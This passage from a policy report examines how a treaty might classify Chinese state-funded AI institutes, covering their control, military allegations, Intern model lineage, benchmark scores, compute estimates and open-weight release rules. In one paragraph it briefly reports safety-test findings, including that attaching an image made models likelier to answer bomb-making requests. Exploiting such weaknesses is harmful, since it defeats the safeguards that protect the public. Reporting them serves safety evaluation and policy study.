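Some of BAAI's recent work has clear civilian users. In June 2026 it presented four AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). One, developed with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, reads magnetic resonance scans of the heart. Wang said that it diagnosed heart disease as accurately as the hospital's leading specialists and could bring that skill to smaller local hospitals, but this was the developer's own assessment. Another agent helps scientists search the literature, design experiments and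 write papers. A third is a personal assistant that let conference visitors talk to digital versions of BAAI's experts. These products show that BAAI works for hospitals and the public, but they don't rule out that it also works for the army.

Shanghai AI Laboratory depends on the Shanghai city government, which funds it and announced it at the city's World AI Conference in 2020. The laboratory's stated aim is to support China's AI industry and produce original research. In July 2024, it and the city government created the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. The joint project is good evidence that the two work closely together, though a company can also set up a joint laboratory with a city.

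Both of the laboratory's known directors had worked in industry. Tang Xiao'ou came from SenseTime, and Zhou Bowen, who had succeeded him by mid-2024, had spent many years at IBM. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* also found some overlap between the laboratory's staff and SenseTime's, but did not measure it. It is unclear who chose the two directors, and their business backgrounds, like Wang Jian's at Zhejiang Lab, are weak evidence of who has the power of appointment.

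### Peng Cheng Laboratory, BIGAI and the Institute of Automation

Peng Cheng Laboratory, in Shenzhen, supplies computing power to other researchers. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites earlier work that identified the Shenzhen city and Guangdong provincial governments as its backers. Some unofficial sources describe both Peng Cheng and Shanghai AI Laboratory as national laboratories. If Peng Cheng is one, the central government probably pays for part of it.

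In 2021 Peng Cheng provided the computing for two of China's most advanced models, Huawei's PanGu-α and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. It is uncertain whether it has done so for advanced models since then. This makes it harder to say whom the institute works for, because a public laboratory paid for part of each private company's model. If a treaty classified models only by the name on the release, both would be commercial. The nuclear-style duty to declare anything the state funds would cover them if free or cheap computing counted as funding, and drafters would have to say so in the text.

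Most of the evidence on BIGAI concerns its origins. Johnson reports that the Party and the city guided the institute when it opened, which is a stronger statement of political direction than any comparable one about BAAI. But this does not establish who now decides what BIGAI trains, or whether it trains large general-purpose models.

The Institute of Automation is the easiest to classify by legal form. It belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which described itself in its 2022 budget as a public institution directly under the State Council, China's cabinet (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2022). Its work, however, resembles that of a group of university departments. The institute would have a strong claim to a treaty exemption for state bodies and a reasonable claim to one for research bodies.

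Institutes of the Academy also publish budgets. The Institute of Computing Technology's 2026 budget describes its duties and internal structure and lists its income and spending. A similar document for the Institute of Automation would show the size of its state grant and, probably, how much it earned from other work. It would be less useful on control. The Academy has legal authority over the institute, but how often it uses that authority is an open question, and a budget wouldn't show it.

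### Testing models and speaking for China

Some of these institutes also do work that governments do elsewhere. Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test AI models for dangerous abilities. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory does a good deal of this testing. Its OpenCompass platform, launched in 2023, ranks Chinese and foreign models, mostly on ability, and also includes existing tests of truthfulness, bias and resistance to attacks designed to confuse a model.

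The laboratory has also created its own safety tests. SALAD-Bench, from June 2024, checks whether a model will help users with biological, chemical or cyber weapons or with manipulating other people. It also measures how well different attacks and defences work. MM-SafetyBench, which tests models that accept both text and images, showed that a model was more likely to answer a dangerous request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, if the user attached a related picture.

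Shanghai AI Laboratory both develops the InternLM models and ranks models that compete with them, and a treaty might need to separate these roles. If an inspectorate asked China for technical experts, the laboratory would be an obvious choice, but it could then help judge a test that applied to its own models. The inspectorate could fairly easily bar experts from cases that involve their employer. It would be harder to deal with what they learned about rival developers.

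BAAI has a similar platform, FlagEval, which mainly measures models' abilities. In 2024 its safety category covered help with cyberattacks and leaks of private information, but also content "harmful to the national image" and slander against the Communist Party. These tests serve the state's political aims, but they don't make BAAI a state body, since private companies must also test for politically unacceptable content under a Chinese technical standard for generative AI.

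Both institutes also help write rules. BAAI has contributed to at least three Chinese national standards, and its chief engineer has chaired an international working group on evaluating language models. In October 2023 both became vice-chairs of an expert committee on AI security under the China Cyberspace Security Association. The committee later published the first collection of Chinese training text officially promoted by the state. Companies often sit on standards committees too, so membership matters less than the vice-chair posts and the committee's official task.

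The institutes help present China's views on AI safety abroad. BAAI has taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and co-hosted the one in Beijing, where participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks" from AI. Institutes also take part in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China abroad. Unlike the scientists at the dialogues, who speak for themselves, the association would be speaking for China. Its membership list and its rules for approving statements would show whether the institutes choose its positions or only contribute expertise.

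China would find it awkward to send BAAI's staff abroad as its representatives and then deny to a treaty body that BAAI had any connection to the state. But sending them doesn't make every BAAI model a state model. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of a body with governmental powers only when the body acts in that capacity. By that logic, if the government gave Shanghai AI Laboratory official authority to test models, China would be responsible for the tests, but holding it responsible for the lab's own InternLM models would require separate evidence.

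### The American allegation against BAAI

In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security alleged in a single sentence that BAAI and the company listed with it, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, had made models and chips "for defense purposes." BAAI may have made the models and the company the chips, or each may have made both. The bureau did not identify a contract, military customer or model in the rule.

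A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, makes these decisions. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a body has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. That standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, but a decision to add a body does imply that several departments saw some evidence against it. The committee can add a body by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The government doesn't have to invite comments first or publish the facts, so outsiders can't tell how good the evidence was.

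The rule's one detail about the connection between the two bodies is that they have addresses on the same floor. It lists a second address for BAAI in room B201D-1, on the third floor of Building 8, 1 Zhongguancun East Road, and puts the company in room B201C-1. The neighbouring rooms suggest a practical link, but they are weak evidence because the area is full of AI firms. Zhipu's address, for example, is in Building 9 at the same street number.

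The listing means that sellers need a licence to supply BAAI with anything American export rules cover, including some goods made outside the United States with American technology. Officials review applications with a presumption of refusal. A treaty that required China to classify BAAI wouldn't lift these restrictions, so BAAI would gain little from Beijing agreeing to call it an academic body unless the United States also reconsidered the listing.

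BAAI called its inclusion on the US Entity List unjustified and asked Washington to reverse it (Cheng 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). It said that its research was publicly accessible, that it took part in international discussions of AI safety, and that its mission was "nonprofit, open-source". In the passages Cheng quotes, BAAI defends its openness but does not directly deny doing defence work.

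Publishing models only partly answers the allegation. An institute can publish most of its models and build another for the army in private. An army can also use a published model without the institute's help, but then "for defense purposes" would be misleading, because it implies that the developer intended the military use. American officials could clarify which case they meant by naming the model.

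In January 2025, two months before BAAI's listing, the United States listed Zhipu and nine other companies, several of them with Zhipu in their names. The reason given in the Federal Register (2025) was that they advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". This is vaguer than the charge against BAAI because it names neither a product nor a defence purpose. Neither charge comes with evidence. The licence rules were similar, but the January rule did not cover the additional foreign-made goods.

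Zhipu is a commercial company, but it received much the same treatment as BAAI. This fits a treaty that covers military training runs by any developer better than one that singles out state institutes.

Independent researchers have better public evidence about Peng Cheng Laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that the laboratory formally collaborates with the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to China's armed forces. It draws on a 2022 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of Chinese cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* concludes that some of Peng Cheng's work is probably for cyber offence and that this makes the laboratory less suitable as a foreign partner.

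The same review has no such warning in its profile of BAAI. In 2024 it named BAAI as one of the most promising Chinese partners for international cooperation on AI safety, a year before the United States put the institute on its list. The researchers used public sources and were looking for safety work, so they could easily have missed a defence contract. Still, their review shows that an outsider who knew Chinese institutes well might not have expected the allegation.

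Even the evidence on Peng Cheng doesn't establish that the laboratory trained a large model for the army. A collaboration can mean joint papers, shared equipment or training for students. A procurement notice from a military buyer, or a paper in which staff of both bodies describe a model and its intended military use, would be much stronger evidence. Such evidence would also be more useful for a treaty than a general finding of "military links", because it would identify the training run that someone had to declare.

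### What the model filings count

Since 2023, companies and public bodies in China have had to file generative AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab studied more than 6,000 of these records through November 2025. Qian found that private companies led both the development of models and their use in services throughout the period, and that state-affiliated bodies became more active but remained secondary.

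The 6,000 records come from two datasets, one of models and one of services that generate text, images, sound or video, so they do not represent 6,000 different models. Among state-owned companies, Inspur had seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Universities and public research institutes also filed models, mostly specialised ones. Tongji University's civil engineers built CivilGPT, for example, and a government centre in Guangxi built a model for legal coordination with South-East Asian countries. Shanghai AI Laboratory was one of the few public bodies to build general-purpose models.

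Qian provides the strongest available evidence against the claim that the state runs Chinese AI as a single project. This partly conflicts with Johnson's account of a national effort, although the two can overlap because a government can set goals for companies it doesn't own. Qian describes local governments competing to attract AI firms by offering them money. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its rewards for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities offer similar payments. Five provinces, including Beijing and Shanghai, account for more than 80% of the models developed and deployed.

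The payments also make the number of filings a less reliable measure of which developers matter. A company has a reason to file a modest model if a city pays it to, so the number rises without much new ability. The registry doesn't record new versions properly either. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as one entry, so a company that released several leading models counts the same as a hospital that filed a single chatbot.

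The registry covers only services for the public in China. It leaves out companies' internal systems, products offered only abroad, and non-public research, including military research. An institute that only published weights for others to use might also have no service to file. If BAAI had built a model for the army, it would not appear in the registry, so the filings can't test the American allegation.

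Registry filings also do not show who controls an institute. An entry for Shanghai AI Laboratory identifies the body that filed, but not whether a city official ordered the model or knew about it. According to Qian's figures, a treaty covering only state institutes would miss most of the models that the Chinese public uses. That is a good reason to cover companies as well, but a poor reason to leave out the institutes, because a count of filings does not show whether one of them involved a very large training run.

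### Documents that would settle control

Five kinds of document would answer most of the questions left open in the first table.

| Document | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Charter | Who appoints and dismisses the council and the director |
| Registration record | Legal form, original capital, supervising department |
| Yearly budget and audited accounts | Public, corporate and earned income |
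| Contracts and computing records for large runs | Who ordered and paid for each run, and for what purpose |
| Release approvals | Who decided to publish or withhold the weights |

The charter would be the best evidence of BAAI's status. If it let the city choose most of the board, BAAI's claim to be private would matter little for a treaty, even if its registration was correct. The budget would be weaker evidence, because a funder may have no say in particular projects. But the two together would show arrangements that neither shows alone, such as a city that appoints no board members but provides all the funding. An institute in that position would have the formal right to refuse the city's instructions but probably couldn't do so in practice.

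Contracts and release approvals are the only two of the five documents that bear directly on training runs. They are also the ones governments and companies are least likely to publish, and those for military work would normally be secret. A treaty could require them only when a run exceeded the threshold, and let a state remove the purpose and the customer's name. Inspectors would still learn whether a ministry, a company or the institute itself had ordered the run.

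Documents can also understate control. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology finding that the Communist Party has extensive control over the administration, staffing and research priorities of Chinese universities. If the same is true of the institutes, a Party committee could settle a question that the charter leaves to the director. Such informal influence would be hard to measure under a treaty, and it also reaches private companies.

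A workable rule would therefore have to rely on what a government can prove. Each state could attach an institute's charter and latest accounts to its declaration, and the treaty could presume state control if officials appointed the director or if the state refused to supply the papers. On present evidence, Zhejiang Lab would count as state-controlled because the province announced its director's appointment. The Institute of Automation would almost certainly be classified the same way. BAAI could rebut the presumption by producing a charter that gave officials no such power. China would then have a reason to publish the charter, and the United States would have to do the same for any laboratory it wanted to call independent.

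## How close the institutes' models are to the frontier

Who controls an institute would matter less if a treaty covered only frontier models and the institute never trained one. Among the Chinese institutes, Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to the frontier. In August 2026, its model Intern-S2-Preview-397B roughly matched Chinese companies' models on many general tests but trailed the best American ones, most clearly on long tasks at a computer. It led on several science tests. The laboratory looks less like a frontier developer when measured by the computation it uses for training. It made its trillion-parameter model of February 2026 by further training a model from Alibaba, which took less than a tenth of the computation set as the EU's threshold.

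The other institutes' best-known recent models are mostly specialised. BAAI's Brainμ reads brain signals. Zhejiang Lab's GeoGPT is for the earth sciences, and Genos, which it built with the genomics company BGI, works on DNA sequences. The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched ScienceOne in 2025 as a tool for researchers. BAAI's Emu3 is broader. Its paper in *Nature* is evidence of good science but doesn't rank the model against a company's chatbot. A specialised model could be the best at its task and still fall outside a treaty on general-purpose models.

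### Where the Intern models came from

| Model | Released or described | Total parameters | Active parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | August 2025 | 241 billion | 28 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B |
| Intern-S1-Pro | February 2026 | 1 trillion | 22 billion | Intern-S1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | May 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-397B | August 2026 | 397 billion | Probably 17 billion | Probably Qwen3.5-397B |

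The gap between total and active parameters comes from a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. Intern-S1-Pro has 512 experts and uses eight at a time, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The laboratory describes Intern-S1-Pro as the largest open science model of its kind. Its size is less unusual among general models. Kimi K2.5, from the company Moonshot AI, also has a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion of them.

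The laboratory built Intern-S1 on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. According to *Intern-S1* (2025), it attached a vision model to this language model and trained the combination on about five trillion more tokens, over half of them scientific. The laboratory says it started from existing open models to make better use of its computing resources and concentrate on science.

Intern-S1-Pro is one step further from Qwen because the laboratory built it by enlarging Intern-S1. It copied Intern-S1's experts until there were four times as many, then trained the result so that the copies would diverge. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a trial of this method on a smaller model. Copying the one or two experts that the old model used most worked slightly better than not enlarging it, while copying a more varied set lowered the score by more than 20 points.

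According to the laboratory's model page, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, the smaller Intern-S2-Preview was "continued pretrained from Qwen3.5". *Open‑Source 35B Intern‑S2‑Preview Rivals Trillion‑Parameter Models on Scientific Benchmarks*, a post on a developer site, dates the model's release to 15 May.

The origin of the 397-billion-parameter version is less certain. The laboratory's paper, *Intern-S2-Preview* (Bai, Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes the model's early training as "continual pre-training", which implies that it started from existing weights, but does not name them. The likely source is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which has the same number of parameters, and the smaller model in the series also came from Qwen3.5. Both sets of weights are public, so an outside researcher could probably confirm or rule out this source by comparing them, without the laboratory's help.

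Company models also supplied some of the training material. Bai and colleagues used Intern-S1-Pro and "other leading open-source models" to write worked solutions for the new model to learn from. For Intern-S1-Pro, the laboratory used other models, including one it had trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, to write about 270 billion tokens of image descriptions. Zhejiang Lab also built versions of GeoGPT from Alibaba and Meta models, and published them as Qwen2.5-72B-GeoGPT and Llama3.1-70B-GeoGPT.

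This dependence limits how far ahead an institute can get, but further training can still add a lot. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of long software-engineering tasks, Qwen3.5-397B scored 43.6 and Intern-S2-Preview-397B scored 61.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, they scored 51.3 and 67.4. If Qwen3.5-397B was the starting point, the laboratory's own work accounts for those gains, and also for a loss of about one point on a test of following complex instructions.

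### General ability

Bai and colleagues compare Intern-S2-Preview-397B with four models from Chinese companies and three from American companies. The table gives five of their eleven general tests, with the best score from each group of companies. Higher scores are better on all five.

| Test | Intern-S2-Preview-397B | Best Chinese company model | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 89.8 | 87.8 (Qwen3.5) | 91.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
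| HMMT-2026 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 92.5 (GLM-5.2) | 97.1 (GPT-5.5) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 61.6 | 62.1 (GLM-5.2) | 69.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 67.4 | 77.9 (GLM-5.2) | 84.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| WildClawBench (long everyday tasks) | 44.7 | 54.2 (GLM-5.2) | 64.7 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The model did not come first on any of the eleven tests, but it had the best score among open-weight models on four of them. All four are question-answering tests, two with text alone and two with images or charts. Its gap to the top score is small on MMLU-Pro, where every model in the comparison scored between 86 and 91, so the test no longer separates them well. The gap is large on Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench, which require a model to work through many steps with real tools. Those two tests probably matter more to a treaty, because a model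 that can carry out long tasks without help could also carry out a long cyberattack.

On four of the five tests in the table, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu, a Tsinghua spin-off, beat the Intern model from the laboratory that Shanghai's city government funds.

The gap between the laboratory and the strongest models of that summer was probably wider than this comparison shows. The comparison omits GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table, as well as Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

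Nearly all the scores also come from the laboratory itself, which ran the tests with its own OpenCompass platform and related software. The exceptions are some Terminal-Bench results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A developer can unintentionally favour its own model, for example by spending more effort on the settings that suit it. The team does seem to have taken some care. It changed the standard SWE-Bench Pro set-up so that models could not find the answers in a project's version history. It also published WildClawBench results that put its model 20 points behind Claude, although it hosts that test itself. An independent ranking based on the same tests for all the models would be much better evidence.

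Intern-S1-Pro had a similar profile in February. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, it scored 74.3, against 85.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 87.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On questions that require searching the web and combining the results, it scored 77.4, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and just behind Kimi K2.5. Over a year the laboratory's MMLU-Pro score rose from 83.5 for Intern-S1 to 86.6 and then 89.8. Companies also improved during that time, and on this evidence the laboratory stayed a few months to a year behind them.

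A treaty would probably cover Intern-S2-Preview-397B if it set its threshold for frontier models at the level of the best open-weight models. Requiring a score within a few points of the best American model on long tasks would exclude it, along with every Chinese company model in the comparison.

### Science tests

The laboratory's lead is in science, and in places it is enormous.

| Test | Intern-S2-Preview-397B | Best Chinese company model | Best American model |
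|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instructions (DNA, RNA and protein sequences) | 56.9 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| MP20 (crystal structures) | 67.9 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| SciReasoner (reasoning across sciences) | 64.0 | 51.7 | 61.2 |
| MolecularIQ (structure of molecules) | 61.5 | 60.9 | 76.4 |
| SciCode (programming for research) | 49.1 | 52.0 | 56.2 |
| ResearchClawBench (whole research projects) | 18.4 | 23.4 | 21.7 |

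Training explains much of the lead in the first two rows. Biology-Instructions is both a dataset and a test, and the laboratory had already trained Intern-S1-Pro on data from it. MP20 comes with 27,136 training examples and 9,046 test examples, and the laboratory calls its version an internal evaluation set. Training on one part of a dataset and testing on another is normal practice. But the task in MP20 is to predict the exact positions of atoms in a crystal, and a model never trained for that would be bound to score badly. The two rows show what specialised training can do, but they are poor evidence that the laboratory's model reasons better than Gemini.

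SciReasoner illustrates how much scores depend on the test set-up. In the Intern-S1-Pro results, that model scored 55.5, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 14. In the August results, GPT-5.5 scored 61.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.4, both within four points of the new Intern model. Company models may have improved that quickly, but a change in test conditions is at least as likely, because the laboratory ran SciReasoner in a "non-thinking" configuration for the earlier comparison, without the long reasoning on which the company models rely.

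The Intern model's lead disappears on tests that more closely resemble a scientist's work. ResearchClawBench gives a model the raw data and background literature behind a real paper, hides the paper, and scores the report the model writes. GLM-5.2 did best on this test. On SciCode, which breaks research problems into smaller coding tasks, all three American models and GLM-5.2 beat the Intern model.

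A treaty might still have reason to consider the narrow results. In ProteinBinder-9, a model designs proteins that attach to nine chosen targets, a step in developing some drugs that could also help someone make a harmful protein. About 4.4% of the Intern model's designs passed the checks, against 2.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, the next best. The test was the laboratory's own, and the designs were checked only by computer simulation. Even so, a treaty that measured only general ability would treat Claude as the more important model for every purpose, including biology.

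Bai and colleagues also show that a developer can add a speciality with very little computation. They trained a separate four-billion-parameter model on biology and ran it beside the unchanged 397-billion-parameter model. For each token, a small program called a router set the weight given to each model's prediction. The average score on Biology-Instructions rose from 56.9 to 60.3, although scores fell on some tasks, such as predicting how well a protein withstands heat. A treaty that counted only large training runs would cover the main model but not the small one that made the system better at biology.

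### How much computation Intern-S1-Pro took

The laboratory publishes the two numbers that a rough estimate needs. Intern-S1-Pro has about 22 billion active parameters, and its continued pre-training used six trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter for each token, the same rule that gave about 10^24 FLOP for the first InternLM, the sum is:

6 × (22 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP

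The laboratory's trillion-parameter model of 2026 took slightly less new pre-training compute than its 104-billion-parameter model of 2023, because the newer model uses only a small fraction of its parameters at any moment. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of full speed could do the 2026 model's new pre-training in a little over three weeks.

The estimate assumes that all six trillion tokens came after the laboratory had enlarged the model, and it leaves out the training the laboratory inherited. Intern-S1 had 28 billion active parameters and five trillion tokens of added training, which gives about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the same method. That is probably a little high, because part of the model handles only images and most of the tokens were text. Alibaba has said that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-235B activates 22 billion parameters, so its pre-training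 would have taken about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the count includes | Total |
|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro's added pre-training | 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The same plus Intern-S1's added pre-training | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The same plus Qwen3's pre-training | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 100 × 10^24 FLOP |

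The figure for Intern-S1-Pro varies by a factor of eight depending on what is counted, but it stays below the EU's threshold either way. Under the strictest proposal, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, even the smallest figure would be about eight times the limit on further training of an existing model.

The last row of company computation is also the least certain part of the sum, and the sum omits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The Intern-S1-Pro team does not give a total for it in its account of the method, but the later Intern-S2 settings allow a guess. Each batch contained 8,192 responses of at most 65,536 tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If every response had run to the maximum length, a batch on a model with 22 billion active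 parameters would have taken about 10^20 FLOP. The laboratory would have needed some 8,000 such batches to match the added pre-training, and well over 30,000 to push the whole lineage past the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The training curves that Bai and colleagues publish for their agent tasks cover 160 steps. The total is therefore unlikely to exceed the threshold, though failed experiments and data preparation would add some computation.

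The smaller Intern-S2-Preview is harder to cover with a compute threshold. It activates only about three billion parameters, according to *Intern-S2-Preview*, a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models. At that size, the laboratory could have trained it on more than five trillion tokens before reaching 10^23 FLOP, the minimum in the earlier sample clause. InternLM claims that the model performs about as well as Intern-S1-Pro on several core science tasks. If so, an institute could reproduce much of its trillion-parameter model's science ability three months later in a training run too small to require declaration.

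### Which chips the institutes use

The infrastructure and pre-training sections of the Intern papers do not name the chips, but the laboratory probably trained Intern-S1 at least partly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and versions made for China, such as the H800. It used FlashAttention-3 and a matrix routine built around TMA, a memory unit in Hopper chips. It is unclear how many of these chips the laboratory had, or whether it owned or rented them. This evidence applies only to Intern-S1, and the laboratory could have trained Intern-S1-Pro and Intern-S2-Preview on other hardware.

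BAAI is on the Entity List, which makes new American chips hard for it to buy, but it is less clear how many chips it has. It could still use chips it bought earlier, Chinese chips, or a partner's data centre, such as Peng Cheng Laboratory's, which Huawei and Baidu used in 2021.

Running the finished models takes far less hardware than training them. According to the vLLM guide, the smaller Intern-S2-Preview can run on a single Nvidia H200, or on two H100s or H800s, so many university departments could use it. Few people seemed to be downloading the larger version from Hugging Face, where InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B* page recorded 404 downloads in a month, compared with 4,067 for the smaller one. The laboratory also offers both models through its own online service, which these counts leave out.

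### Data that would settle the matter

A log of each large run would replace most of the estimates above. It would need to list the type and number of chips, the running time, the tokens processed and the weights the run started from. Developers already have these figures because they need them to plan the next run. For Intern-S2-Preview-397B, the most useful entry would be the starting weights, since Bai and colleagues do not give a total for its pre-training tokens either. Reinforcement learning would need its own entry, with the number of batches and their average length, because its share of the computation is the hardest for outsiders to estimate.

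An independent evaluator with no model of its own could compare the ability of the Intern models and the leading company models by testing them under the same conditions, with reasoning switched on for all of them, and including at least one set of problems that no developer had seen. It would also need specialised tests in biology and chemistry, since a general score would not reflect what the Intern models do best.

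Neither a log nor a test of published models would cover a model that an institute kept to itself. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a scientific reason to publish its best work, and its model page calls Intern-S2-Preview-397B its "most capable" multimodal model for science and long tasks. But its papers would look the same if a ministry had asked it to build a stronger model in secret. The best outside check would be to compare a laboratory's chips with the training runs it reports. If it had enough chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP but reported only runs of 10^24, it would have to explain what it used the remaining chips for.

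## What open release changes

Once an institute publishes a model's weights, it controls only its own copy. It can take down the download page, but people who already have the file can keep it, change it and pass it on.

Open release complicates all four ways a treaty could classify a state-funded institute. If the institute is classified as part of the state, officials can direct it but not a foreign hospital or army that runs its model. Publishing weights is normal scholarly practice, which supports an academic classification, but release can also end a research exemption that covers only unreleased work. A commercial classification is harder to apply because the institute may give a model away while others earn money from it. Compute thresholds apply regardless of ownership, but they can miss a strong model that someone built from published weights with little additional compute.

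A duty that depends on the owner therefore has to take effect before release, while nobody else has a copy of the model. The EU's notification duty for the largest models takes effect that early. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must estimate a model's training computation before the large training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP.

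The Commission's powers after release work less well on open weights. It can demand information, test the model, order the provider to recall it from the market, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would shut down a hosted chatbot, but if the weights had been published, it would only remove the download page, and copies already downloaded could still be used. An institute with little turnover would face a maximum fine of €15 million, which the Commission might struggle to collect if the institute had no staff or assets in the EU.

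Governments have much more power over closed models than over open ones. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes an unpublished letter of 12 June 2026 in which the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences before offering its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released only days earlier, to any foreign person. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would have come too late to keep them from foreign users.

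A treaty could require developers to give testers a model some weeks before publishing its weights. The delay would probably do less harm to an institute than to a company that would lose sales while it waited.

### The EU's open-source exceptions

The AI Act is more lenient towards open-source releases in four provisions: Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6) (Linux Foundation Europe, *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, 2025).

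Article 2(12) covers AI systems, such as finished applications. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5, or have transparency duties under Article 50. If Zhejiang Lab released the whole GeoGPT application under such a licence, it might have to do little more than tell users that they were dealing with a machine. The exception probably would not cover an institute's tool for diagnosing brain disease, because the tool would be high-risk.

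Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts providers of open general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and guidance for companies that build on the models. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider qualifies if its licence lets anyone access, use, change and distribute the model, and if it publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. Article 54(6) exempts such providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Neither exemption applies to models that pose systemic risk, so open release reduces the duties for medium-sized models but not for the largest ones.

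If a Chinese institute's uploads counted as commercial, Article 54(6) would leave regulators with no one in the EU they could easily question. They would have to write to Beijing or Shanghai to ask about a missing data summary.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is not open-source if it limits the model to research, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses or above a certain number of users. The 2023 InternLM release would probably not have qualified, because companies had to apply before using it in products. Intern-S1-Pro should qualify because its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use.

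This is a problem for the academic view, because an institute that restricted its model to researchers would have a better claim to be doing science but would lose the exceptions. Wernick and Meding suggested research-only licences as one way to protect researchers. Under the guidelines, such a licence could require an institute to do paperwork from which a fully open release is exempt. Zhipu, a company with thousands of customers, could probably keep the exceptions for an open model below the systemic-risk level, because the guidelines allow optional paid services alongside a free model.

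When a partner builds a developer's model into a product and sells it in the EU, the developer can avoid being the model's provider if it has clearly excluded distribution and use there. A developer that uses a fully open licence can't do this, because a licence with that exclusion would not let everyone use the model and so would not be open source.

The guidelines allow safety terms that are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. A ban on using a model to design weapons might meet this test. The institute could enforce the ban only against users it could identify and sue, and it could seldom do both with a foreign army.

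### Published weights in American export rules

American export rules mostly don't cover published technology or software. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online federal regulations, unclassified technology or software falls outside those rules once it is available to the public without limits on further distribution, which includes being posted on a public website.

There are two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under control, and so do files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make the frame or receiver of a gun. So American regulators already accept that posting a file online need not free it from control. A treaty could apply the same principle to weights that testers had found could help someone make a biological weapon. The rule would not retrieve any copies, but it would make the upload a breach, and institutes would know this before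 publishing.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to control some weights directly, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) puts the threshold at 10^26 operations and explains that the rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the strongest published one. The threshold could therefore "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* put it, as developers published more powerful models.

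The effects stayed theoretical because BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria, and the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. But if a treaty copied the floating threshold, any party could raise the limit for everyone by having an institute publish one very large model.

The US listing of BAAI restricts what the institute can buy but has little effect on models it has already released. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) covers most of the practical questions.

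| Action | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|
| An American company downloads BAAI's published weights | No ban. BIS has no power over imports, and the list does not forbid buying from a listed body |
| BAAI downloads an American open-weight model | No licence needed, because published weights are outside the rules |
| An American company does basic research with BAAI and both are free to publish it | No licence needed for the results, but some input data may need one |
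| An American company sends BAAI advanced chips | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |
| A separate Chinese company builds on BAAI's weights | The listing does not cover it, unless it acts as a front for BAAI |

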